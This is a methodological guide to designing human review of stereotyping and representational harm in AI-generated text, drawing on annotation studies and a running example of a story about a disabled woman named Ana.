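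The team must first decide whose standard the reviewers will apply. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In the descriptive approach, reviewers give their own opinions, as in a survey. In the prescriptive approach, the team writes one definition and every reviewer applies it, even those who disagree with it.

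In one experiment, three randomly assigned groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", one with detailed guidelines and one with only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
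| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People who had the short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinions, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same posts. A team that gives reviewers only one sentence about stereotyping will therefore probably collect personal opinions, even if it describes them as applications of a rule.

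A survey of personal views can show what share of disabled readers object to a passage and which passages divide them. It can't easily show that a verdict is mistaken, because a reviewer who misread the passage looks the same as one with an unusual opinion. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a survey also needs dozens or even hundreds of reviewers for each passage to capture a representative spread of views.

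A shared definition lets a team check whether a passage contains what the definition describes. If reviewers disagree, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and both problems can be fixed. But the results don't show whether anyone minds the passage. Röttger and colleagues warn that a single definition may sideline minority views if marginalised people have no part in writing it.

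Whether to give reviewers a definition depends on how the team will use their verdicts. A company that wants to know how disabled readers receive Ana's story needs those readers' own views. If it wants to know whether a new version of its model writes fewer such stories than the old one, it needs a fixed definition. A team can also do both with separate reviewers. In *D3CODE* (2024), 4,309 people from eight regions rated how offensive messages were. Half saw a note defining "extremely offensive" language, and the other half relied on their own idea of it.

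Even questions about personal views can differ in meaning. *Discipline and Label* (2024) gives two examples of questions that invite a subjective answer, one asking whether the reviewer thinks a statement is hate speech and the other whether it offends them. A reviewer may answer the two differently, since people who aren't offended themselves may expect others to be, as many of Gadiraju and colleagues' participants did.

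### One question at a time

"Is this passage harmful?" combines at least six questions, and reviewers need different kinds of knowledge to answer them.

| Question | What reviewers need to know | A possible answer for Ana's passage |
|---|---|---|
| Does it portray a social group? | What the passage says | Yes, it describes a disabled woman and comments on disability in general |
| Is the portrayal accurate? | Facts about the group | Partly. Disabled people do graduate and find work, but determination and support don't overcome every barrier |
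| Is it offensive? | Their own reaction, or other people's | Some readers will object and others won't |
| Does it reinforce a stereotype? | Which stereotypes exist, and how readers respond to them | Probably, the idea that disabled people are there to inspire others |
| Who could be harmed? | Who reads it, and who deals with those readers | Disabled readers, and disabled people whose colleagues read it |
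| How badly? | The likely consequences | Perhaps slightly for one passage, and more if the model keeps writing such endings |

Merging these questions can make people seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose two reviewers read 100 passages and agree on which 20 are offensive and which 30 reinforce a stereotype, with 10 passages doing both. The team asks them only whether each passage is "harmful". One reviewer takes this to mean that it is offensive, and the other that it reinforces a stereotype. They give different answers for 30 passages, and their kappa is only 0.21.

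Two reviewers may both call a passage harmful, one because it is false and the other because it is insulting. If they are asked only whether it is harmful, the team will record agreement and never learn that their objections differ. Accuracy in particular needs its own question, because reviewers can believe a pattern is both real and harmful, as the raters in StereoTales sometimes did.

When the questions are asked separately, their order can affect the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. People found hate speech in 46.6 per cent of tweets when that question came first, 39.3 per cent when it came second, and 41.3 per cent when both questions were on one screen. None of these layouts is obviously right, and *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026),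 which varies the same choice in a test of seven language models, treats every version as defensible. A team that compares two models should therefore use the same layout for both, and it can randomise the order within each review to measure how much it matters.

Many projects save time by asking later questions only after a "yes" to an earlier one. In *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025), reviewers first judged whether a comment was offensive by looking for pejorative words or expressions. They judged whether it targeted a group only if they had found it offensive. This may suit hostile comments on the news, but Ana's story has no pejorative words, so reviewers would answer "no" to the first question and never reach the one about the group.

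Follow-up questions also give reviewers a reason to answer "no". According to *Annotation Sensitivity*, survey researchers have found that people sometimes give incorrect answers to shorten a questionnaire. If each "yes" leads to five more questions, some reviewers will learn to avoid it. Giving every reviewer the same short set of questions removes that incentive, though it takes more time.

Reviewers may need to answer several questions about severity. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four people with experience of disability rated 175 prompts that might lead a language model to harm disabled users. They rated severity on three scales: how urgent a response was, how serious the legal consequences were, and how much harm a person might suffer. The researchers didn't combine the ratings, because dangerous physical advice may break no law, and denying someone the vote may put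 nobody in immediate danger.

Agreement fell as the questions called for more judgement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for the type of disability a prompt concerned, 0.63 for how harmful it was, and between 0.43 and 0.56 for the three severity scales. A single overall score would have hidden that the reviewers largely agreed on the type of disability.

### Choosing how reviewers can answer

Yes-or-no answers are quick and easy to count, but they work best for narrow questions. Kim, Tanase and Mallon also had pairs of reviewers label 525 model responses as harmful or safe. The average kappa was only 0.31, with 0.18 for erasure and 0.09 for pity, a category that also covers glorification and so would include Ana's passage.

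They attribute the low figures to real disagreement among disabled people, since reviewers using the same rubric agreed much more about physical harm and stereotyping. That is plausible, but a rubric can be clearer about some categories than others. The figure for pity and glorification is also rough, because it comes from only 33 responses to the 11 prompts that targeted that category.

A rating scale records degrees of harm, but people use scales differently. In the same study, one reviewer's median rating of the prompts was 2 out of 5 and another's was 4. If the team had counted every rating of 3 or more as harmful, the first would have passed at least half of the prompts and the second would have flagged at least half. Yet the reviewers ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99.

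Teams can avoid numbers by having reviewers compare passages. For *Ruddit* (2021), a collection of Reddit comments, people saw comments in sets and chose the most and the least offensive in each. The score of a comment is:

score = (times chosen as most offensive − times chosen as least offensive) / times shown

The score lies between −1 and 1. If Ana's passage appeared in eight sets, and reviewers chose it as the most patronising five times and the least patronising once, it would score 0.5. The method is efficient because, in a set of four passages, the two choices determine the order of five of the six possible pairs.

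A ranking doesn't show where harm begins. Reviewers ranking four passages have to put one first and one last, even if all four are insulting or all four are harmless. Ranking suits a team deciding which passages to deal with first. To decide which are acceptable, the team also needs yes-or-no verdicts on some passages at different points in the ranking.

Written reasons help a team understand the verdicts, but they take time to write and are hard to count. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that reviewers record which guideline each verdict rests on. In most projects nobody records this, so a team can't tell whether two reviewers applied the same rule. If several reviewers mark a passage as harmful but none can find a guideline that fits, the guidelines probably have a gap. A short comment box is still useful for objections that nobody anticipated.

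Reviewers also need a way to say that they can't tell. Participants in *D3CODE* could choose "I do not understand this message", but that covers only one kind of uncertainty. A reviewer may understand every word of Ana's passage but need the rest of the story, or may have the whole story and still be undecided. The team should offer these three answers as separate options, because more text would help a reviewer who needs context but not one who is undecided after reading everything. None of the three should count as "not harmful".

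### Revising a rubric: historical words for disability

*An Annotation Protocol for Diachronic Evaluation of Semantic Drift in Disability Sources* (Jain, Di Bonaventura and colleagues, 2025) shows how a team can revise its questions after a trial. The researchers wanted to trace how words for disability changed meaning in historical texts. Reviewers saw a sentence containing one of these words, with the sentences before and after it.

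In the pilot, five researchers judged uses of "abnormal", "cripple", "demented" and "downie". They could mark each use as derogatory, not derogatory, not about disability, or unclear because the scanned text was illegible. If a use was about disability, they also chose between "mental" and "physical". Three problems emerged.

- "Demented" was often a medical classification that readers would now find stigmatising, and "cripple" could be a plain description or part of a harsh passage. A choice between derogatory and not derogatory was too crude for either.
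- Blindness and deafness fitted neither "mental" nor "physical".
- "Downie" was usually somebody's surname.

For the second round, Jain and colleagues replaced "downie" with "blind" and wrote new questions. Reviewers now judged whether the word was a formal diagnosis or common language, whether the disability was cognitive, sensory or physical, and where the intent fell on a five-point scale. They could also add a comment. The points on the intent scale were:

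1. neutral, and still acceptable today
2. neutral, but outdated
3. mildly pejorative or stigmatising
4. strongly pejorative or insulting
5. highly offensive or dehumanising.

Twelve researchers, 11 of them computer scientists, labelled the new sentences in groups of three. Agreement on intent was poor, with kappa for the groups ranging from −0.13 for "cripple" to 0.24 for "blind". For "demented", kappa was only 0.02 but the reviewers' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.52, so, as with the disability prompts, they agreed more about how to rank the sentences than about the exact ratings.

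The scale probably caused some of the disagreement, because it combines several questions. The difference between points 1 and 2 depends on what people accept today, whereas point 4 depends on how the writer meant the word. The description of point 5 also mentions violent or cruel contexts. When a word is outdated, well meant and part of a cruel passage, reviewers have to decide which of these facts matters most.

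The three reviewers seem to have judged different things when they rated a sentence about technical witnesses who "forgot the cripple seated at the far end of the room". They gave it 2, 3 and 4. One said the context was neutral and factual, while another seems to have gone by how offensive the word is now. Some reviewers also said their rating would depend on whether they judged the marked sentence or all three sentences. Separate questions about the writer's attitude, the surrounding passage and the word's acceptability today would have shown where they disagreed.

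Jain and colleagues didn't measure agreement in the pilot, so nobody can tell whether the revision improved it. They also chose the descriptive approach, which welcomes different interpretations. That is reasonable for studying how people read old texts, but it means a low kappa could reflect either different beliefs or a confusing scale, a difficulty that Röttger and colleagues describe. Jain and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, a field for reasons and reviewers with experience of disability.

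### Turning community knowledge into criteria

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) let community members supply the standard. The study concerns images, but it traces a rubric from those members' first remarks to its use by someone who never met them.

The researchers held online workshops with ten blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom, eight people from the Indian state of Kerala and nine from Tamil Nadu. British participants received £75 and Indian participants 500 rupees. Each group discussed two objects:

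- the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille (United Kingdom)
- the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat (Kerala)
- the Pallanguzhi, a board game, and the Mridangam, a drum (Tamil Nadu).

Participants judged whether each generated image or real photograph could represent the object to the general public. They then listed what a good picture must show. Blind participants heard a description of each image's shape, material and colour, and most brought a sighted friend or relative to discuss it with.

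Johnson and colleagues sorted the remarks into visible features and the reasons for wanting them. They turned the features into yes-or-no criteria and grouped the criteria under themes drawn from the reasons. For example, blind participants disliked pictures in which a guide cane looked like a walking stick, because most people who use walking sticks are sighted. The cane's rubric therefore rules out wooden walking sticks and curved handles, and requires a long stick with white sections and a tip. An image is appropriate only if it meets every criterion.

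For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, write its own rubrics. Its rubric for the saree was close to the community's, but the one for the braille notetaker required a screen for "visual feedback", which is useless to a blind person.

The community rubrics also left things out. Johnson and colleagues dropped any feature that participants disagreed about, such as red tape on a cane. They learned in the workshops that red tape often means the user is deafblind, so the rubric omits a detail that matters to a smaller group. They acknowledge that dropping contested features may favour dominant views. Blind participants consistently preferred notetakers with braille keyboards, partly because these emphasise tactile culture, but an image with an ordinary keyboard can still pass the rubric.

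The rubrics, as applied by the researchers, agreed with the participants' majority verdict on more than 80 per cent of the workshop images. This is a weak test, because the same verdicts had shaped the rubrics. Another problem is that the drum's rubric reached 88 per cent agreement by rejecting all 16 images, including the two or so that most participants had accepted.

### What an outsider and a model made of the criteria

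A harder test is whether someone who wasn't at the workshops can use the rubric. For each object, the researcher who had led the workshops, a colleague who had not met the participants, and GPT-4o all applied it to 50 new images. The table shows how often each matched the workshop leader's final verdict and, for comparison, how often rejecting every image would have matched that verdict.

| Object | Images the leader accepted | Colleague's agreement | GPT-4o's agreement | Agreement from rejecting everything |
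|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 64% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 88% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 92% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 94% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 94% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |

The colleague's agreement was lowest for the guide cane, at 0.64, and was 0.88 for the braille notetaker. These figures are not corrected for chance, and the last column shows that some of them mean little. Rejecting every notetaker would have scored 0.92, higher than the colleague's 0.88.

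The two researchers compared their notes and traced many of their disagreements to the wording. One criterion required the cane to have "sections that are a white color". The colleague took the plural to mean at least two sections, while the workshop leader would have accepted one. They disagreed on this criterion for six of the 50 images. Changing the wording to "at least one section" would remove the ambiguity, but it could resolve at most six of the 18 cases in which their final verdicts differed.

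Other criteria depended on things that only the workshop leader knew. One was that a Kasavu saree must not have "heavy embellishments". Participants had told the leader that a patterned gold border was fine but extra decoration on the rest of the cloth was not. The colleague, who hadn't heard this, allowed no embellishment. The two agreed on this criterion for only 58 per cent of images, yet their final verdicts on the saree matched for 94 per cent, because most images failed for other reasons. A team that checks only final verdicts would miss this disagreement until the images improved.

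GPT-4o was too lenient for five of the six objects. It approved 17 per cent of the boats, although the workshop leader had accepted none. It did better than rejecting everything would have done only for the guide cane. On individual criteria, it agreed with the leader 98 per cent of the time about whether a cane had white sections, but only 39 per cent of the time about whether braille dots formed valid cells. Newer models can probably detect such details better, but they would still have to guess what participants meant by "heavy" unless someone wrote it down.

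The guide cane is a surprising exception, because GPT-4o matched the workshop leader more often than the human colleague did. Johnson and colleagues gave the model the themes along with the criteria, which may have helped. Either way, the human colleague did not apply the rubric well.

None of these figures can be carried over to text, because reviewers can see a cane's colour and check a notetaker's appearance against a photograph, but they have no such reference for whether a story is respectful. The procedure is easier to transfer. A team can collect objections to passages, separate the wording people object to from their reasons, and give reviewers both. It can then have someone who missed the discussions apply the rubric to new passages, and compare the answers one criterion at a time. The researchers counted a criterion as met when the image was cropped so that the relevant feature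 was out of sight. A team reviewing text should replace that rule, because with three sentences from a longer story, it would often count a criterion as met only because the context was missing.

### A short rubric for Ana's passage

The rubric below applies this procedure to the objection that Gadiraju and colleagues' participants made to stories like Ana's. It is only an illustration, and disabled people would need to correct it before a team used it. Under its definition, a passage glorifies disability if it holds up a disabled person as an inspiration for something that would not earn other people such praise. Reviewers answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", and mark the words that support each answer.

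| Question | Answer "yes" if | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the passage portray a disabled person? | It states or clearly implies that someone is disabled | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Does it present this person as an inspiration? | It describes the person as inspiring, moving or teaching others | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Is the praise for something ordinary? | People would rarely call a non-disabled person inspiring for it | Yes | Cannot tell |
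| 4. Are barriers mainly for this person to overcome? | It gives more credit to the person's effort than to changes made by others | Yes | No |

A passage meets the definition if the answers to the first three questions are all "yes". The fourth concerns a related harm, the suggestion that disabled people who don't succeed haven't tried hard enough, so the team counts it separately.

The reviewers agree on the first two questions because the answers are in the text. Ana's story "became an inspiration" to many and shows that disability is no limit to success. On the third question, Reviewer A notes that in the passage Ana only graduates and works on innovative projects, which many people do. Reviewer B replies that "her story" refers to earlier events, in which she may have done something remarkable. Both readings are reasonable. The rest of the story might settle the matter, or one of Desimone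 and Alonso Alemany's matched stories about an Ana who wears glasses might. If that Ana also graduates and nobody finds her inspiring, Reviewer A has a stronger case.

More text is less likely to settle the fourth question. The passage credits "determination and the right support" and says anyone can reach their goals whatever barriers they meet. Reviewer A thinks this leaves the barriers in place and leaves it to Ana to get past them. Reviewer B points out that support comes from other people, and that Ana later helps make the world more accessible. They disagree because the word "mainly" is vague, as "heavy" was for the saree.

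The team could replace the question with a stricter one: "Does the passage name a barrier that someone else removed?" Both reviewers would answer "no", since the passage never explains what the support was. But a story that mentions a new ramp once and spends a page on Ana's courage would get a "yes" and look better than it is. Precise wording makes agreement easier but may miss what people originally objected to.

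Suppose the full story shows that Ana did nothing unusual, and Reviewer B changes the third answer to "yes". The passage now meets the definition, but the reviewers may still disagree about whether it does harm. Reviewer A may be tired of stories in which disabled people exist to encourage others, while Reviewer B may be glad to read about a disabled woman with a degree and a good job. The team can put this question to a separate panel of disabled readers who haven't seen the rubric, then report both that the passage meets the definition and how many of those readers object to it.

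## Running the review: independence, discussion and care of reviewers

The team found the vague word "mainly" in its rubric only because Reviewers A and B had answered separately. If B had seen A's answers first, B might have adopted them, and the team would have recorded an agreement that didn't exist. A session should therefore collect every reviewer's answers before anyone compares them. The table shows one way to do this with 12 reviewers and 50 passages.

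| Step | What reviewers do | What the team keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Learn what they will read, how the team will use their answers, what they will earn and how to stop | Their consent |
| Practice | Answer eight passages alone, then get feedback | Questions that confused several people |
| First judgement | Answer 50 passages alone, each reviewer in a different random order, with a few control passages hidden among them | Answers, marked words and the order |
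| Discussion | Talk about the passages that split the panel | The arguments on each side |
| Second judgement | Answer the disputed passages again, in private | New answers beside the old ones, with a reason for each change |
| Debriefing | Learn what the team withheld, and say how the work affected them | Complaints, and changes for next time |

### Briefing and practice

The briefing should include examples as well as the rubric. In the main experiment of *Annotation Sensitivity*, participants read definitions of hate speech and offensive language, then saw example tweets that contained one, both or neither. They could reopen the definitions at any time. Examples of "neither" are worth including because reviewers who have seen only harmful examples may start to see harm in harmless text.

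Practice passages give people time to settle in. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the other seven. The same three tables always came first, so they may have been harder, but it is still safer to leave practice answers out of the results.

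The right feedback for reviewers depends on whose standard they are applying. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), people labelled a trial set of comments on news articles and got feedback so that they could adjust their criteria before the real work. This suits a review with a shared definition. If the team wants personal views, it should correct only misunderstandings of the instructions, because a reviewer who hears that Ana's passage is "really" harmful will no longer give their own opinion of it.

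Reviewers also learn from practice how much harm to expect. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that the frequency of disease in one set of images affected people's decisions about the next set. The practice passages should therefore contain roughly the same share of harmful text as the real ones.

### What reviewers should not know yet

People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how strongly a language model's suggestions can anchor people on a task with no single right answer. Crowdworkers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and the pandemic, and chose labels from a list of 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked unaided, and others saw the labels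 GPT-4 chose.

Without suggestions, a majority of the five people chose 40 per cent of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, this rose to between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the screen presented them. Saying that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. When the screen highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, all five people agreed on 38 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent when people worked unaided. A team that saw only the 38 per cent figure might have wrongly credited the agreement to a clear rubric.

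The suggestions also changed what the labels seemed to show about the community. Unaided crowdworkers found four excerpts in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

The crowdworkers seem to have been paying attention. Schroeder and colleagues hid two questions with nearly undisputed answers among each person's excerpts, and people failed about 12 per cent of these checks whether or not they saw suggestions. Such checks help find reviewers who click at random, but they would not have revealed this anchoring. People felt more confident with suggestions but worked more slowly. They took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

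Anchored verdicts are especially misleading when a team uses them to test its software. GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the labels of unaided people and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The second score partly measured GPT-4's agreement with its own suggestions.

*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), which studied posts that combine images and text, came to the more reassuring conclusion that hints from a model had a negligible effect. Its annotators had a kappa of 0.59 with hints and 0.57 on 500 new posts without them. But kappa measures how much annotators agree with each other, so it can miss anchoring that moves them all in the same direction. Suppose two reviewers each mark 30 of 100 passages as harmful without hints, and 20 of these are the same. With hints, each marks 50, and 38 are the same. Kappa is 0.52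 both times, although each reviewer marks two-thirds more passages as harmful with hints.

In Beck and colleagues' study, participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category, but just 31 per cent of errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counted. These results suggest that reviewers checking an LLM's verdict on Ana's story would probably notice if it had got her job wrong, but would be less likely to notice if it had misapplied the definition of glorifying.

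People who were more favourable to AI let more errors through. Participants who saw three wrong answers at the start were no more careful later than those who saw three right ones. A team therefore can't count on reviewers to learn from experience that a tool is unreliable.

Both experiments used crowdworkers, and Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists or people with ties to the community might be better at resisting a model's suggestions. Until someone tests that, reviewers should make their first judgement without seeing the flag's score, the words that triggered it or any LLM verdict. For the same reason, they should not see colleagues' answers before then.

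The model's name can bias reviewers through its reputation, even though it doesn't suggest a particular answer. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), two people rated models' replies to users' accounts of personal conflicts. They saw the user's prompt, the reply and the rubric, but not which model had written the reply or how the researchers had accessed that model. A team comparing an old model with a new one needs the same precaution, or reviewers may rate the new one higher because it is new.

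Reviewers have a right to know that a machine may have written the text, even though some may excuse the text for that reason, as one participant in Gadiraju and colleagues' study did. The team can tell everyone this at the briefing and say that it will explain the remaining details afterwards.

### The order of passages and questions

The passage a reviewer reads before the story about Ana can change how they judge it. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, examined three crowdsourced datasets and found that a label sometimes made the same label more likely on the next item and sometimes less likely. A reviewer may find Ana's story mild after a page of slurs but patronising after a respectful story about a disabled lawyer.

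If every reviewer reads the passages in the same order, this effect biases their judgments in the same direction, and the shared bias looks like agreement. Giving each reviewer a different random order spreads the effect across passages so that it largely averages out, though it doesn't remove it. If the team records each order, it can check afterwards whether reviewers judged Ana's passage more harshly when they read it alongside particular passages.

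The layout of the questions can also affect how people label text. *Annotation Sensitivity* randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. People who were asked about hate speech and offensive language on one screen labelled 26.8 per cent of the tweets as hate speech. Those who judged a whole batch for hate speech and then went through it again for offensive language labelled 33.5 per cent as hate speech.

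Tiredness may also affect reviewers' labels. In one experiment, people labelled 59.0 per cent of tweets offensive when they judged a batch for offensiveness first, but 54.4 per cent when they did so on a second pass, after 50 judgements about hate speech. The experiment can't separate fatigue from the effect of having just thought about hate speech. A team can at least offer breaks and compare answers from the start and end of a session.

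Beck and colleagues' experiment gives another reason to make every answer take the same effort. Half the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer correct figures than the other participants but accepted more wrong ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed (68 per cent with the extra work and 66 per cent without). A team that wants written reasons should therefore ask for them with every verdict.

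### When harm is common in one batch and rare in another

A reviewer's idea of harm can also shift with how much of the batch is harmful. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, had 84 students act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. At first the proposals were split equally between clearly unethical, ambiguous and harmless ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that would make them itch and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

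For half the students, the mix of proposals stayed the same, and so did their standards. For the others, the share of unethical proposals fell in steps to about 4 per cent, and they began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had accepted earlier. The difference between the two groups was far larger than chance would normally produce (z = 4.98).

In simpler experiments with coloured dots, people counted more shades as "blue" as blue dots became rare, even when they were warned about this, told to be consistent or paid to be consistent. They counted fewer shades as blue when blue dots became more common.

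Research on X-rays and airport baggage has found the opposite. People searching for something rare tend to become more reluctant to report it, and miss rates can rise from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the true figure is probably lower. Professionals were affected about as much as novices.

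Feedback seems to explain much of the conflict. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift in threshold was almost one standard deviation larger when people were told after every image whether they were right. People who keep hearing "correct, nothing there" learn that targets are rare, while people who keep answering "no" without feedback may start to wonder whether they are missing something and lower their threshold. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes both effects and tests them on experts and novices looking at blood cells. According to Caruso and colleagues, that study found that the threshold rose with feedback in both groups but did not shift significantly in either direction without it.

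In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts reported more fractures when fractures were common, while novices reported more when they were rare. The evidence was modest (p = 0.04), but a specialist panel and a public panel might likewise drift in opposite directions on the same text.

None of these experiments used stereotypes, and *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* points to findings that social context shapes the effect. Levari and colleagues' proposals are probably still the closest comparison, because reviewers of harmful text have no answer key and so rarely get feedback on each verdict. If the same effect occurs with passages, reviewers who read only flagged text will become tolerant of borderline cases, and reviewers who read only unflagged text will become strict. But knowing that software has flagged a passage could make reviewers of flagged text stricter, by leading them to expect harm.

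This affects the estimate of how much a flag misses. In the example from the section on selection, reviewers judged 120 of 200 flagged passages harmful and six of 300 unflagged ones. If the rarity of harm in the unflagged set led them to object to three more borderline passages, the estimate of recall would fall from 38 to 29 per cent, although the flag had not changed.

Mixing the two sets is a simple remedy. Ten batches, each with 20 flagged and 30 unflagged passages, would cover all 500, and about 13 passages in each batch would be harmful. Reviewers wouldn't know which set a passage came from, and the team could separate the results afterwards. Any mix affects judgments, since a reader who sees only a few harmful passages in a hundred might judge Ana's passage differently. But keeping the mix constant makes it fairer to compare flagged with unflagged text, or one month with the next.

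The team can then use the hidden control passages to check whether standards drift anyway. Suppose each of the 12 reviewers gets five borderline passages in the first batch and five others in the last, with the two sets swapped for half the reviewers. If 24 of the 60 early verdicts on these passages are "harmful" and 36 of the 60 late ones are, the panel's threshold for harm has probably fallen. Without this check, the team could mistake the drift for a change in the model.

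### Which disagreements discussion can settle

After the first judgements, the team can see which passages the panel disagreed on. *ToxiREX* (2026), which labels toxic comments in their context, offers a useful way to sort these disagreements. Its annotators rechecked their own answers while seeing everyone's choices, corrected their mistakes and gave each remaining disagreement a category. The table applies this scheme to Ana's passage.

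| Kind of disagreement | Meaning | An example for Ana's passage |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Someone made a mistake | A reviewer overlooked the word "inspiration" |
| Orthogonal | Both answers are correct | One reviewer calls the glorifying a stereotype and another calls it demeaning |
| Conditional | It follows from an earlier disagreement | Two reviewers differ on the verdict only because they differ on whether Ana did something ordinary |
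| Disjunct | None of these explains it | Two reviewers know the same facts and still differ on whether the praise belittles her |

Discussion should clear up errors quickly. Orthogonal disagreements need a form that lets reviewers choose both answers, and conditional ones disappear if the panel settles the earlier question. In practice, one answer often depends on several others, and the researchers often found it difficult to categorize a disagreement. Their method also risks anchoring, because an annotator who sees that everyone else chose differently may decide that their own answer was an "error" when it was a minority opinion.

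More information can sometimes replace a discussion. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) separates ambiguity, where the item is unclear, from disagreement, where people apply different criteria, and brings people together only to resolve disagreement. A and B's dispute over whether Ana did anything unusual is mostly ambiguity, so they should read the rest of the story before they debate it. Their dispute over "mainly" is about criteria, so they should discuss it.

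In the *Judgment Sieve* procedure, people who disagree explain their criteria to each other and then write a guideline for similar cases. For example, A and B might agree that a story puts the burden on a disabled character if it describes a barrier but never suggests that anyone else should remove it. The next panel could apply that guideline to a story about a deaf student, but would get little help from a verdict on Ana's passage alone.

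There is good evidence that discussion helps when a question has a right answer. *Cicero* (2018) let crowdworkers argue over several turns about relations between things named in a text and about word associations. They became much more accurate than people who could read only one round of arguments. A single dissenter with a good argument can, in principle, persuade everyone else, and several turns give people a chance to find the source of a misunderstanding.

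That result doesn't carry over easily to representational harm. If one reviewer persuades eight others that Ana's passage is harmless, there is no answer key to check whether the group has learned something or given in to a confident speaker. Discussion may be more useful for finding out why people disagree. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) uses consultation this way instead of settling hate speech labels by majority vote. The researchers report that working together helped their annotators understand each other's perspectives and showed how differently people had interpreted the labels.

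### Real and false agreement

In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators first judged each sample alone, then saw the majority vote and flagged the samples where they disagreed with it. The group discussed every sample that had been flagged or had no majority. For flagged samples, the person who had flagged it spoke first. They usually reached a consensus, and recorded "No consensus" when they didn't. A separate label, "Cannot say", meant that everyone agreed the sample couldn't be judged without more information.

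The separate labels and letting the dissenter speak first are both worth adopting. The weakness is that a discussion took place only if someone in the minority saw that others disagreed and asked for one. Otherwise, the majority vote became the final answer. Someone who is shy, tired or junior may not ask. A safer rule is to discuss every split passage, or a random sample of them, without anyone having to object.

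Discussion can also put pressure on reviewers to agree. Suppose six of nine reviewers call Ana's passage harmless and three call it harmful, but after half an hour of discussion all nine say aloud that it is harmless. The team then asks for second judgements in private, and two reviewers still call it harmful. The spoken vote alone would have recorded a consensus that those two did not share.

The team can look for this pressure across many passages. If 20 passages split six to three, there are 60 minority answers and 120 majority answers. Suppose reviewers change 30 of the minority answers and six of the majority answers, which is half of the first group and 5 per cent of the second. The difference could mean that majorities put pressure on people, or that majorities were usually right. Reviewers' written reasons help to tell these apart. A reviewer who writes "I hadn't noticed that the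 story never names a barrier" is describing an argument, while one who writes "everyone else seemed sure" is describing only the confidence of the others.

Status matters as well as numbers. A professor of disability studies may know more about the history of a stereotype than anyone else in the room, but if the professor speaks first, community reviewers may keep a personal objection to themselves. It seems sensible to hear community reviewers first, and to have someone other than their employer lead the discussion. Even then, a lone disabled reviewer among eight other people may feel they have to speak for all disabled people.

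### Limiting distress

Reviewers spend hours reading text that most people would rather avoid. Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, warn that repeated exposure can cause vicarious trauma, psychological harm from other people's suffering. They recommend a proper briefing, regular contact during the work, limits on exposure, access to psychological support and a debriefing at the end. They also want people to have both anonymous and individual ways to say how the work is affecting them.

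Reviewing flagged text is harder on some people than on others. Kirk and colleagues cite a study in which women and liberals found hateful material more disturbing than men and conservatives did. Community reviewers read unflattering text about people like themselves, and even a mild passage may remind them of something that happened to them. A team that recruits disabled women because they notice more in Ana's story is also asking them to bear more of its effects.

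Warnings let people prepare or decline. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that warnings can reinforce distress, but think the benefits probably outweigh that risk. A specific warning, such as "These stories may treat disabled people as pitiable or inspiring", is more useful than "some content may offend". Reviewers can also infer from a specific warning what the team is looking for, so everyone on the panel should see the same wording.

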